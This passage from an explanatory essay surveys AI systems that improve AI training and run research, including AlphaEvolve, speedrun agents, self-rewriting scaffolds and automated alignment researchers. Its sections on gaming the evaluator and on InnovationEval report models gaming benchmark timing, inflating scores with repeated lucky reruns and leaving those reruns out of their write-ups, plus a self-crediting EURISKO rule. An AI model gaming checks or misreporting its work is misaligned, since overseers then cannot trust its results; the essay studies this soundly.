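Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025) is the best-known system of this kind. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. AlphaEvolve then picks a promising program from its database and prompts a Gemini model to edit it, supplying other past attempts and their scores. It runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness.

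The mutations are far from random, though, because the model was trained on an enormous amount of code. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models, needed millions of samples and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. The two systems differ in other ways, but AlphaEvolve also did worse when Novikov and colleagues ran it with only a small model. Results were worse, too, when they showed the model the same starting program every time, so that it couldn't build on earlier successes. Trial and selection reduces the need for understanding, but a proposer with more knowledge of code still wastes fewer trials.

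DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini. Much of training is multiplying large grids of numbers, and a small, heavily used program called a kernel does each multiplication by cutting the grids into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the tile size, scoring each candidate by how fast the kernel ran on real chips. Novikov and colleagues used half of a collection of realistic shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing. With the rule AlphaEvolve found, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule human experts had written, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

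The gap between those two figures is a small example of Thorstad's bottleneck argument. A 23% speedup shortens the time spent in the kernel by about 19%. If that saves 1% of total training time, the kernel accounts for only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by 32% for one important model. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of the computing power in Google's data centres, and held up both on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen and after Google put it into use. AlphaEvolve also simplified a chip circuit, but this was less impressive because other design software found the same improvement later in the process.

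Gemini has therefore helped shorten its own training, which is real feedback from a model to its own design. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of the feedback loop takes months. If every round took three months and cut training time by another 1%, halving the training time would take about 17 years. Faster training also improves AlphaEvolve's search only if Google uses the savings to train a better model.

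According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company now regularly uses the system to help design its AI chips, and in two days the system found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain is far bigger than 1%, probably because Klarna's code had more room for improvement than Gemini's.

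### Speedruns and noisy scores

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a much simpler version of the loop. An agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text it hasn't seen. The agent can change the training method but not the scoring. It can try up to twelve edits an hour, or nearly a hundred overnight.

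Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports a much larger experiment of the same kind. The company gave agents built on 18 models a total of 153 runs at the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights in as few steps as possible. Training ends when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. Competitors mainly work on the optimizer, the part of the training algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The agents had no internet access and couldn't change the data, the random seeds used to test records, or the program that checked their claims.

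The models started from a method that takes 3,290 steps, and the best human entry takes 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 reached 2,920 and closed 54%, while GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 and closed 8%. Fable saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the remaining 7.7 days, so its returns fell steeply. Its result still compares well with those on Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, an earlier benchmark that Prime Intellect mentions, where agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days.

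Most of the models came up with similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better models differed from the rest mainly in how they dealt with noise. Training the same model twice gives slightly different losses, because each run starts from different random numbers. A useless change can therefore look like progress, and the more changes an agent tries, the larger the part luck is likely to play in the best result.

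The size of this problem follows from the contest rules. To claim a record, an agent had to train its model eight times and get an average loss below 3.27859. The extra margin of 0.00141 below 3.28 cuts the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand. If the noise follows a bell curve, the standard deviation of a single run's loss must be about 0.0013. The luckiest of 20 useless changes, tried once each, would then look about 0.0024 better on average than it really is. Even under the eight-run rule, 100 claims from methods whose true average loss is exactly 3.28 would have nearly a 10% chance of producing a false record.

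Weaker models tended to make the opposite mistake. They abandoned whole families of ideas after one bad run and discarded small gains that fell short of the threshold on their own. Some also blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful technique because of bugs in its implementation. Stronger models repeated a borderline result on three random seeds and ran the full eight only when it looked worthwhile. Prime Intellect had given the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of roughly 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. In 42 runs the agent also found that the loss changes a little even with the same seed, because the chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. This second kind of noise is much smaller, so an agent that compares two methods on the same seed can detect smaller differences with the same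 amount of compute.

The strongest models also revisited old decisions. A change that did nothing earlier can help once other parts of the method have changed, and one that used to help can become useless. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had given up on, while Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms that had led to its previous record. When single changes stopped helping, Fable tried pairs of changes that each made results worse alone but improved them together. A loop that keeps only single improvements can't find such pairs. Testing every pair takes many trials, since 100 possible changes make 4,950 pairs, so choosing which ones to try takes some insight.

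Insight can also suggest a mathematical improvement that a trial then shows doesn't help training. The optimizer in the speedrun repeatedly applies a formula to even out the size of an update in different directions, ideally to 1. With the standard settings, the sizes ranged from 0.68 to 1.13. Kimi K3 built a small simulation and found settings that kept them between 0.999 and 1.001 in high-precision arithmetic. But when it trained the model with these settings, the loss was slightly higher, at 3.2890 instead of 3.2868.

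The ranking of the models is only approximate. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising. The 10-step gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3's best run therefore means very little, but the gap of about 500 steps between Fable and GPT-5.5 is much harder to explain by luck.

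### Gaming the evaluator

The loop improves whatever the evaluator measures, which may not be what its designer wanted. In earlier speedrun experiments, Prime Intellect's agents misused the number of samples to pass the statistical test and stopped runs too early. The company tightened the rules and had another model audit every run hourly. It stopped these audits after hundreds of reports showed no cheating, but kept checking the results.

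Results on the CIFAR speedrun were much worse. The aim is to train a network on a single GPU, as quickly as possible, to sort tiny pictures into ten categories with 94% accuracy. Researchers gave Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt. Fable started from the record solution, which takes 1.98 seconds, and made it 22% faster by the test's own clock. When the researchers removed the changes that exploited the clock and ran the result 200 times, the real improvement was 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds.

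That 7.6% is still a record. Fable got it mainly by training first on pictures shrunk from 32 pixels wide to 24, then moving up to full size. A 24-pixel picture has only 56% as many pixels, so the early steps need much less computation. The method was common in contests with larger pictures, but nobody seems to have used it in this one. Four of Fable's five attempts included some form of it.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't improve the record solution. Starting from an older one, they gained about 23%, measured by the same timing method, mostly by shortening training. The researchers had lengthened training to make sure that the starting version passed, so some of this gain came only from removing their safety margin. In one attempt, Opus listed the idea of using smaller pictures but never tested it, because it wrongly believed that existing solutions already did this.

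Fable's tricks included preparing the training data before timing began, whereas the starting solution prepared it during the timed run. Fable also made the program sleep for 60 seconds before each timed run to let the chip cool, and resubmitted its code until it ran on a faster machine. In its notes, it distinguished these tricks from speedups it called "genuine". In several attempts, the tricks began after Fable had finished its legitimate work and the test software prompted it to keep improving, so evaluators may be most at risk of being gamed when a model runs out of legitimate improvements.

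All three models gamed the timing measurement. Fable, which found the best real improvement, did so more persistently and cleverly than the others, so it was also the hardest to grade. Without the regrading, a loop would have passed the tricks on to the next version along with the real gains, and that version's starting score would have been inflated. A loop that runs for many generations with increasingly capable proposers needs an evaluator that improves as they do.

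### Programs that rewrite themselves

In the speedruns, the agent improves a separate model's training but does not change itself. Lenat's EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb, which were pieces of code. Lenat ran it on several subjects, most famously a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. EURISKO fought simulated battles overnight, and Lenat sifted the results. Its fleets won the American championship in 1981 and 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%.

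The simulated battles were a fairly good evaluator of fleets, but EURISKO had only a crude way to judge its own rules. Each rule had a score for its worth, which rose when the rule helped make a valuable discovery. One rule earned a very high score by listing itself as a contributor to other rules' discoveries. Lenat responded by putting part of the program where the rules couldn't change it.

EURISKO eventually ran out of useful new rules. Small edits to a short piece of code often produce something meaningful, but random edits to a longer rule mostly produce nonsense, and the program contained too little knowledge about the world to separate promising edits from silly ones. Lenat concluded that such a program needs a huge stock of common sense, and spent much of the rest of his career writing one by hand in a project called Cyc. No published measurement seems to show whether later versions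 of EURISKO were better at finding improvements than earlier ones.

Language models have absorbed a great deal of the knowledge that EURISKO lacked. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used GPT-4 to revive the idea of a program that rewrites itself. They began with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks GPT-4 for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also code, it can work on itself:

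1. Define the score of an improver as the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks.
2. Run the improver on its own code, using that score.
3. Use the resulting improver to improve itself again, and repeat.

GPT-4's weights and the scoring stayed fixed, so only the scaffold could change. The practice task was to work out a hidden rule from examples, some of them wrongly labelled. Over one to three rounds, the average score rose on new examples of the same task. Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers after four rounds and tried it on five kinds of task it had not practised on, and it beat the original on all five. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on one logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

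This is good evidence that the program became better at improving other programs, but it is less clear whether it also became better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues warn that one can happen without the other. Walsh makes the same distinction at a larger scale. The loop also depended heavily on the model inside it. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the improvers got worse from round to round.

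Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a larger system. It drops the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires and tests each change on programming problems instead. It starts with one simple coding agent and runs the following loop:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the records of its own attempts at the problems and propose a new feature for itself.
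3. Have it write that feature into a copy of its code.
4. Test the new agent, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, because their changes may help once combined with later ones. After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files, ways to handle long documents, and a step for reviewing their own work.

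The same benchmarks guided the search, so these results do not cleanly measure performance on unseen tasks. But Zhang and colleagues found that the new features also helped on other benchmarks and with other models, so the agents probably had not just adapted to one set of questions. The agents could change their own tools and working procedure, but the underlying models and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed.

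Zhang and colleagues assume that a better coding agent is better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task. They also have some evidence from a comparison run in which the original agent wrote all the modifications, however good later agents had become. That run did worse than the full system, which suggests that improved agents wrote better modifications. The evidence is indirect, because the agents being modified soon differed between the two runs.

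### Putting the improved agent in charge

Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, reported a more direct test in July 2026 with a system called AIDE². *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of Weco's results by the consultancy Noqta, describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent called AIDE tries to write better code for tasks such as machine learning problems. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites AIDE's code, tests the new version on a range of tasks, and keeps it only if it beats the previous best.

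AIDE² ran by itself for eight days and made 100 attempts to improve AIDE. It rejected about 90% of them and produced seven successively better versions. Weco compared two of these with the version its own engineers had tuned by hand for two years, using test sets that were not used in the search. Noqta reports that both beat the human-tuned version on machine learning problems, competitive programming and weather forecasting. One of them had cut its prompts to a sixteenth of their length, which let it make more attempts within each evaluation's fixed dollar budget.

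The outer loop could change AIDE's search strategy, prompts and safeguards, but not the models, which were Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one. According to an unofficial summary by iCompaas, the budget and the hidden tests also stayed fixed. The outer loop selected on hidden test scores that AIDE couldn't see, so gaming the visible scores helped less. On a separate test of writing kernels, the original AIDE gamed its score 63% of the time, the human-tuned version 42%, and one of the evolved versions 34%.

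That is progress, but a system that cheats a third of the time still needs supervision. Weco's chief executive, Zhengyao Jiang, claimed in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that a strict interface had reduced gaming to zero. Jiang expects people's work to move towards designing evaluators, which would leave them in charge of the part of the loop that needs the most judgement.

Weco then put one of the improved versions of AIDE in charge of the outer loop. It levelled off sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but its final results were not significantly better. The system has not reached the stage Weco calls "ignition", where the improved agent is a better improver than what came before, and Weco doesn't think the system is near an intelligence explosion.

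Halving the number of steps matters because an explosion depends on speed, but it doesn't help much if both versions level off at the same performance. A shared limit is roughly what one would expect if, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue, a scaffold can raise a fixed model's performance only so far. The improved agent may also have had a small lasting advantage that went undetected, because errors in measuring the inner agents make it harder to compare the outer ones.

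Weco also has a scale for rating such systems. According to iCompaas, Weco places AIDE² one level above the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Weco considers autonomous but slower than human researchers. Weco is rating its own product above a rival's, so the ranking deserves some caution, but AIDE² was held to a tougher comparison with humans.

### What a trial costs

All these self-rewriting programs leave their underlying models unchanged, in large part because training a model takes far more computing power than testing a new scaffold, which only requires running the agent on some problems. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they didn't attempt this because training large models would take too much computing power.

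The speedruns do test training methods, but this is practical only because the models are tiny. Even so, Fable's best nanoGPT run used eight powerful GPUs for 8.7 days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. Developers usually increase the training data in proportion to the number of weights, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation to train. A single trial on a model with 124 billion weights would therefore take about a million times as much computation as one in the speedrun, which makes a loop that rejects nine changes out of ten impractical.

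The obvious solution is to search with small models and apply the winning methods to large ones, but a method's score on a small model may be a poor predictor of how well it works on a large one. Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that methods from its speedrun would work at scale, and a change that helps in autoresearch's five-minute training runs could be useless in a run that lasts months. Developers can check the best few candidates on larger models, but each check is expensive, and the search will still miss any change that helps only at full size.

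AlphaEvolve avoided this problem when it sped up Gemini's training. It could time a kernel directly, without training a model, and the new tiling rule left the mathematics of the multiplication unchanged. This reliable test took little compute, which made it possible to improve the training of a full-size model. But like Chiang's compiler, the faster kernel does the same job as before, so it doesn't make the resulting model more capable. Confirming that a change did make the model more capable would take trials that use far more compute.

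## Inventing new methods and running whole research projects

The speedrun agents began with a training method that already worked and could measure whether each edit improved it. The people who invented such methods had to choose a problem, think of an approach, build it, find out whether it worked and convince other researchers that it did. Walsh doubted that a machine could make this kind of progress just because it was good at something else.

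### Rediscovering a human invention

One way to test Walsh's doubt is to pick a recently invented method, find a capable model that has never seen it, and ask the model to invent something as good. The research group Epoch AI did this in a test called InnovationEval, with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) as the method to match. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the test.

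*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduces SDPO, a method designed to fix a weakness in how developers train language models to write code and solve problems. Usually, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A popular version called GRPO gives each attempt a credit equal to its mark minus the group's average mark. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so every token in a successful attempt gets +0.75 and every token in a failed one gets −0.25, even if the only mistake is one wrong symbol in a hundred lines of code. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing.

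A failed program usually comes with some explanation, such as an error message, and SDPO puts it to use:

1. The model attempts a problem.
2. A testing program runs the attempt and returns feedback, such as a division by zero on line 73.
3. The same model rereads its attempt with the feedback in front of it, and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token.
4. Training moves the model, without the feedback, towards those revised probabilities.

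The credit for each token is therefore

log [ P(token, given the feedback) / P(token, without the feedback) ].

If the model gave a token a 60% chance at first and 6% after reading the feedback, the credit is the logarithm of 0.1, or about −2.3. A token whose probability doesn't change gets zero. On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised a small model's accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts.

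SDPO combined existing ideas. Developers were already using strong models to correct weaker ones token by token, and it was widely known that a model could often fix its code after reading an error message. Hübotter and colleagues saw that a model given such feedback could act as the teacher of the same model without it. SDPO is a fair target for a test of invention because its central idea fits in a sentence and builds on material that any recent model has learned.

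Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing training method and 3,000 GPU-hours each, and asked them to develop a new technique to beat it. The models had no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. If SDPO's gain is taken to be the 7.6 points from the programming problems, 15% is about 1.1 points. Even this improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable's technique did not improve performance.

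Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When the models got stuck, they reran almost identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only briefly in its write-up, and for only some of the measurements. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check every result carefully, which removes much of the benefit of handing over the research.

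Fable's failure is harder to interpret than Sol's. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities on frontier AI research, which may have lowered its score. Fable still closed most of the gap to the human record in the nanoGPT speedrun, with fewer GPU-hours than Epoch allowed.

### When the model already knows the method

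By the time Epoch finished its report, developers had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, so these models no longer had to invent the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, ran several experiments with negative results and gave up. It then presented as its main novelty a different change, which contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave the original Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

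Supplying the idea did not close the gap, and Owen and Bye conclude that execution is a bottleneck too. Even a known idea could fail in practice. Hübotter and colleagues found that two adjustments made SDPO's training significantly more stable. One keeps the teacher from changing too quickly, for instance by averaging it over recent versions of the model, and the other changes how training measures the distance between teacher and student. A researcher who implemented only the central idea might see the training go wrong and blame the idea, much as Grok 4.5 did in the nanoGPT speedrun.

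The task called for a novel technique, which may also have discouraged the models from copying a published one faithfully. Simply asking them to reproduce SDPO would be a cleaner test of execution.

InnovationEval also covers just one invention so far, which may be unusually hard or easy to match. Owen and Bye expect results to change quickly because the recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

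### Papers that pass peer review

Other researchers have let AI systems choose their own topics and submitted the resulting papers to a conference. The best-known example is the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, Sakana unveiled the system in 2024 and published results from an upgraded version in *Nature* in March 2026. The system comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, plots the results, and writes and reviews the paper.

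The 2024 version started from code templates that people had written for particular topics. The second version does not need them. It explores a branching tree of experiments and continues from the promising ones. Sakana submitted three papers generated by the second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, where the reviewers did not know which papers came from an AI. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

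That was a milestone for a system that did every step itself, but it is weak evidence of research skill. Workshops are less selective than the main conference, and this one accepted about 70% of submissions. Only one of the AI Scientist's three papers was accepted, which is below that rate, but three papers are too few to show that it was worse than its competitors. If each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, at most one of the three would get in about 22% of the time.

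Kirgis and colleagues also criticize peer review more broadly. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI-generated papers are also cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If a system writes poor papers that each have a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions will produce at least one acceptance 89% of the time.

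Some developers disclose their failures. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with six agents, each responsible for a different stage. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required an AI as first author. The agents tended to fall back on whatever was common in their training data, depart from the plan when implementation became difficult, and lose track of earlier work on long tasks.

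### Six days on someone else's question

Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call shadow evaluation, which gives an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, so the agent can't look up the answer. They wanted reviewers who knew the question better than a busy conference referee would, so people who have spent months on the same problem grade the agent's paper.

They used two NeurIPS 2026 submissions. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control separately by changing the weights. The goal of the other was an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data, such as medical or financial records, becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old. The alarm has to work without the correct answers for the new data and shouldn't go off when the data have changed harmlessly.

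An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question with internet access, time on powerful GPUs and $3,000 to spend on the model itself. It could start other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues set a deadline of five days and added a sixth when the agents submitted papers that the AI reviewers had rejected. The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not help with the research.

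The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 for the personality paper and 1 for the alarm paper on a scale from 1 to 6. Beforehand, the median estimate among twelve of the project's collaborators was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, debugged rented GPUs and produced literature reviews that impressed the authors. Of the eleven collaborators who said what they had expected, nine had thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. Earlier agents did much worse. On *EXP-Bench*, a benchmark of 461 research tasks from published AI papers, leading agents produced complete, working experiments only 0.5% of the time. The tasks differ, so comparing the two results doesn't give a rate of progress, but engineering was no longer the main obstacle for the newer agents.

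The agents' first hypotheses were not bad either, and both authors said they resembled the authors' own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they tested them. In the personality project, the agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. It ran a quick test of one, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent on the alarm project tried six approaches in its first fourteen hours, mostly on artificial data, and rejected them all. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that looking inside the model gives an alarm no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals doesn't show that no signal would work.

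Kirgis and colleagues describe five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, and treated small experiments on hand-picked or synthetic data as sufficient.
- They responded uncreatively to problems with the research design. When an AI reviewer criticised the foundations of a paper, the agents narrowed its claims and added caveats instead of designing a better experiment.
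- They didn't backtrack far enough. They reran individual experiments, but neither abandoned a failing project and started again.
- They managed resources badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper finished hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.
- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

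The reviewing agent never accepted a draft, and it identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. So the agents had sensible criticism but couldn't use it to produce a better project. The reviews mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. It's also unclear how good the reviewing agent was, because an agent that rejected every paper would have rejected these two as well.

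These results come from only two questions, so they can't show how often agents would fail on others. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible bias. The companion essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the idea for the method to coauthors at the UK AI Security Institute. None of these possible biases would make the papers look better than they were.

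Huxiu also reports that some experts blame the scaffold and think a more restrictive one would fix part of the problem. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by repeating the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which was an improvement, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. The Opus agents had spent too little, but Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for writing.

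The researchers had also asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after reading the records of earlier pilot runs. This was a small test of self-improvement, with one model redesigning another's working procedure. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules around without addressing the basic problems. It reasoned from weak evidence no better than the research agents had when they studied personalities and alarms.

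### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In another experiment, agents built on the same model, Opus 4.8, outperformed experienced researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked the agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. The behaviours included deceiving users, agreeing with their mistakes and revealing private information.

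Other agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method and write a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. It would then train the model for about half an hour on one GPU and post the model's score where the other agents could see it. Another AI checked the code for cheating before each training run. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

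The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the product of n shares raised to the power 1/n. If a method achieves 0.5 on two tests and nothing on the third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by raising its scores on some tests and ignoring the rest. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general capability.

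For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and proposed 30 methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Running a team of five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and excluding GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

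The people were at a serious disadvantage because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods per behaviour, compared with about four for the people. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by luck. On three of the seven behaviours, every human idea scored zero, in some cases because it damaged general capability, so the agents had little to beat. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

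The improvements look genuine. The top method for each behaviour also beat the untreated model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents reran the same method to get a lucky score, as in InnovationEval, but only one attempt reached the top three for its behaviour.

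Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet could create training data but not new training methods. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model it trained scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, close to the released model's 72%. Sonnet had used only about 2,400 training examples, but it was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic's own training had to serve many other purposes. Sonnet therefore helped train a stronger model, though it improved that model's behaviour and not its capabilities.

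### Why agents succeed on some projects and fail on others

The obvious difference between Anthropic's experiment and the shadow evaluations is that the alignment agents had a clear score, so they knew after each attempt whether they had made progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations had only reviews, and repeated rejections don't show which of two bad drafts is better. Agents also do badly when they have to decide for themselves what to measure. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (November 2026) reported that five models fell short of the target on 25 machine learning challenges in which agents develop their own experiments and ways of evaluating them.

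But InnovationEval had a clear score too, and the models still failed. The same is true of *ResearchGym* (2026), which gives an agent the materials from a published paper without its method and asks it to beat existing methods on the paper's measurements. An agent built on GPT-5 beat them in only 1 of 15 attempts. It was impatient, managed its time poorly and was too confident in weak hypotheses, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations. In one run, though, it beat the solution from a paper that a leading conference had selected as a highlight.

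A clear score may also encourage a model to report its work less honestly. In InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol searched for lucky results and left this out of its write-up. On the alarm project, which had no score to raise, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant attempts to game the evaluation in their main runs. The contrast is only suggestive because it rests on two projects.

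Mistakes can be harder to catch without a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are difficult to supervise, so automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Anthropic's ten behaviours avoid most of this problem because earlier research had already produced good tests for them.

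Fast feedback that takes little compute explains more of the pattern. Each of Anthropic's trials took about half a GPU-hour, so 3,000 GPU-hours would allow 6,000 of them. In one set of experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, each run took about six hours on four GPUs. At that rate, 3,000 GPU-hours allow only 125 trials, and a researcher has to choose them much more carefully. Similarly, the start-up Intology needed huge amounts of computing power to beat the human baseline on a benchmark in which agents train small language models to answer questions better, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

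Quick trials don't guarantee good ideas, though. A run of the CIFAR speedrun takes about two seconds, yet *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* classes most of the changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made as "shallow", meaning small adjustments to an existing method. The cost of trials also can't explain the results of the shadow evaluations, since the Opus agents gave up on ideas after small experiments and left most of their money unspent.

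The successful agents also worked mainly with known methods. Of the methods that Anthropic's agents proposed for reducing agreement with users' mistakes, 98% trained the model on its own better answers, an approach already in the literature. Of those proposed for reducing power-seeking, 95% used a standard family of techniques that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model called Luna fits this pattern. The researcher's prompt, which The Decoder reproduced in part, covered the training settings, the choice of GPUs, the launch scripts and how to verify the run. Sol did work that might previously have occupied a team of senior researchers, but carrying out a training run from such instructions doesn't require inventing a new training method.

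Agents can produce unusual ideas when asked for them, and people also recombine old ideas, as SDPO's new combination of familiar parts shows. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner had a language model rate novelty out of 100, the best human ideas on two of the behaviours scored 36 and 41, and the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. Two further agents, which could submit only ideas that the judge considered novel, raised those scores to 64 and 66. Their methods did as well or better on the main score, but in the wider behavioural audit one did much better than the ordinary method and the other did worse. The novelty scores may be unreliable, because a language model may be a poor judge of what is new.

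Anthropic's agents also had an easier starting point. They worked on small models that had not had specialised training against the ten behaviours, so a sensible use of known techniques could achieve a lot. The InnovationEval agents had to beat a strong method that other researchers had already improved, so the easy gains were gone. This is a small-scale example of Thorstad's fishing argument. Anthropic's result is therefore a poor guide to how well the same agents would improve the best existing training methods, which an intelligence explosion requires.

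The skill the models lacked seems closer to general good judgement than to a separate talent for AI research. The agents in the shadow evaluations began with much the same ideas as the human authors, and the later models in InnovationEval had already learned the idea they needed. They fell short when an experiment gave disappointing results and they had to work out whether the idea, the code or the experiment was at fault. People need the same skill when a laboratory experiment or a business plan goes wrong.

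## Whether stronger general models are better at AI research tasks

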